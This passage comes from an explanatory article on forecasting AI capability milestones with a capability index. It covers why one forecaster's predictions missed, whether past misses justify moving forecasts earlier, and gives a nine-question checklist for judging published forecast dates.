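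He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise, treating a gain from 2% to 4% as comparable to one from 10% to 12%, when 10% to 20% is closer.

A capability index prevents the second mistake. On a steep benchmark like ARC-AGI, going from 2% to 4% takes 3.4 ECI points and going from 10% to 20% takes 3.9, while going from 10% to 12% takes only one. The first mistake is just as easy to make with an index.

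Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. People did underestimate test scores, mathematics and AI companies' revenue, but that isn't enough reason to assume that every AI forecast underestimates the pace of change, especially a forecast about adoption.

### Do the misses justify a correction?

Most of the large errors were in the same direction, but they come from only a few events, so ten bad forecasts may provide only two independent reasons to move every forecast earlier. Reasoning models caused the failure of the September 2024 line, and uncertainty about whether their faster pace would last explains many of Todd's misses. The November surprises for Epoch AI's trend and for the AI Futures Project both reflect rapid recent progress at Anthropic.

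Extrapolating a trend has also overestimated progress. GPT-3.5 scored about 119 in March 2022 and GPT-4 scored 126 a year later. A line through those two scores predicts about 134 for March 2024, but the record then was 126.5. Four of the six year-ahead forecasts in the table above were also too high, though one only barely. Two speed-ups and one stall are too few to show that the next change of pace will be another speed-up.

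Each large miss came soon after a change of pace, when most of the data in the fit, or in the forecaster's memory, was from before the change. This supports giving the new pace more weight than the old one when recent growth is faster and there is an independent reason for it, such as a new training method. Todd's habit of splitting the difference between the two paces made his forecasts less accurate. The misses don't show that forecasters should always predict earlier dates.

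The combined range for 200 points already moves the date earlier to account for past misses, because its centre uses growth of 17 points a year instead of the fitted 14. Moving it earlier again would count the same evidence twice. The misses are a better reason to keep the range wide. The largest year-ahead error in the table was eight points, about seven months of progress at 14 points a year, and it came from a method that had been accurate until then.

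### A checklist for a published date

A reader who comes across a forecast date for an AI milestone can ask the following.

1. What index value stands for the milestone, and has anyone tested whether models near that value can do the work?
2. Do the current score, the growth rate and the threshold all come from the same version of the index?
3. Which models did the forecaster fit, from what date, and did they choose the rule before seeing the result?
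4. What would the date be if growth halved or doubled? If the published range excludes both answers, the forecaster needs a good reason.
5. Does the range cover the date itself, or only the growth rate or the next model's score? What probability does it carry?
6. How likely does the forecaster think it is that AI never reaches the threshold?
7. If the forecast converts index points into hours of work or research speed, does the range include errors in the conversion?
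8. How did the forecaster's earlier predictions turn out over a similar length of time, counting the ones that were too early as well as too late?
9. What score, by what date, would make the forecaster change the forecast?
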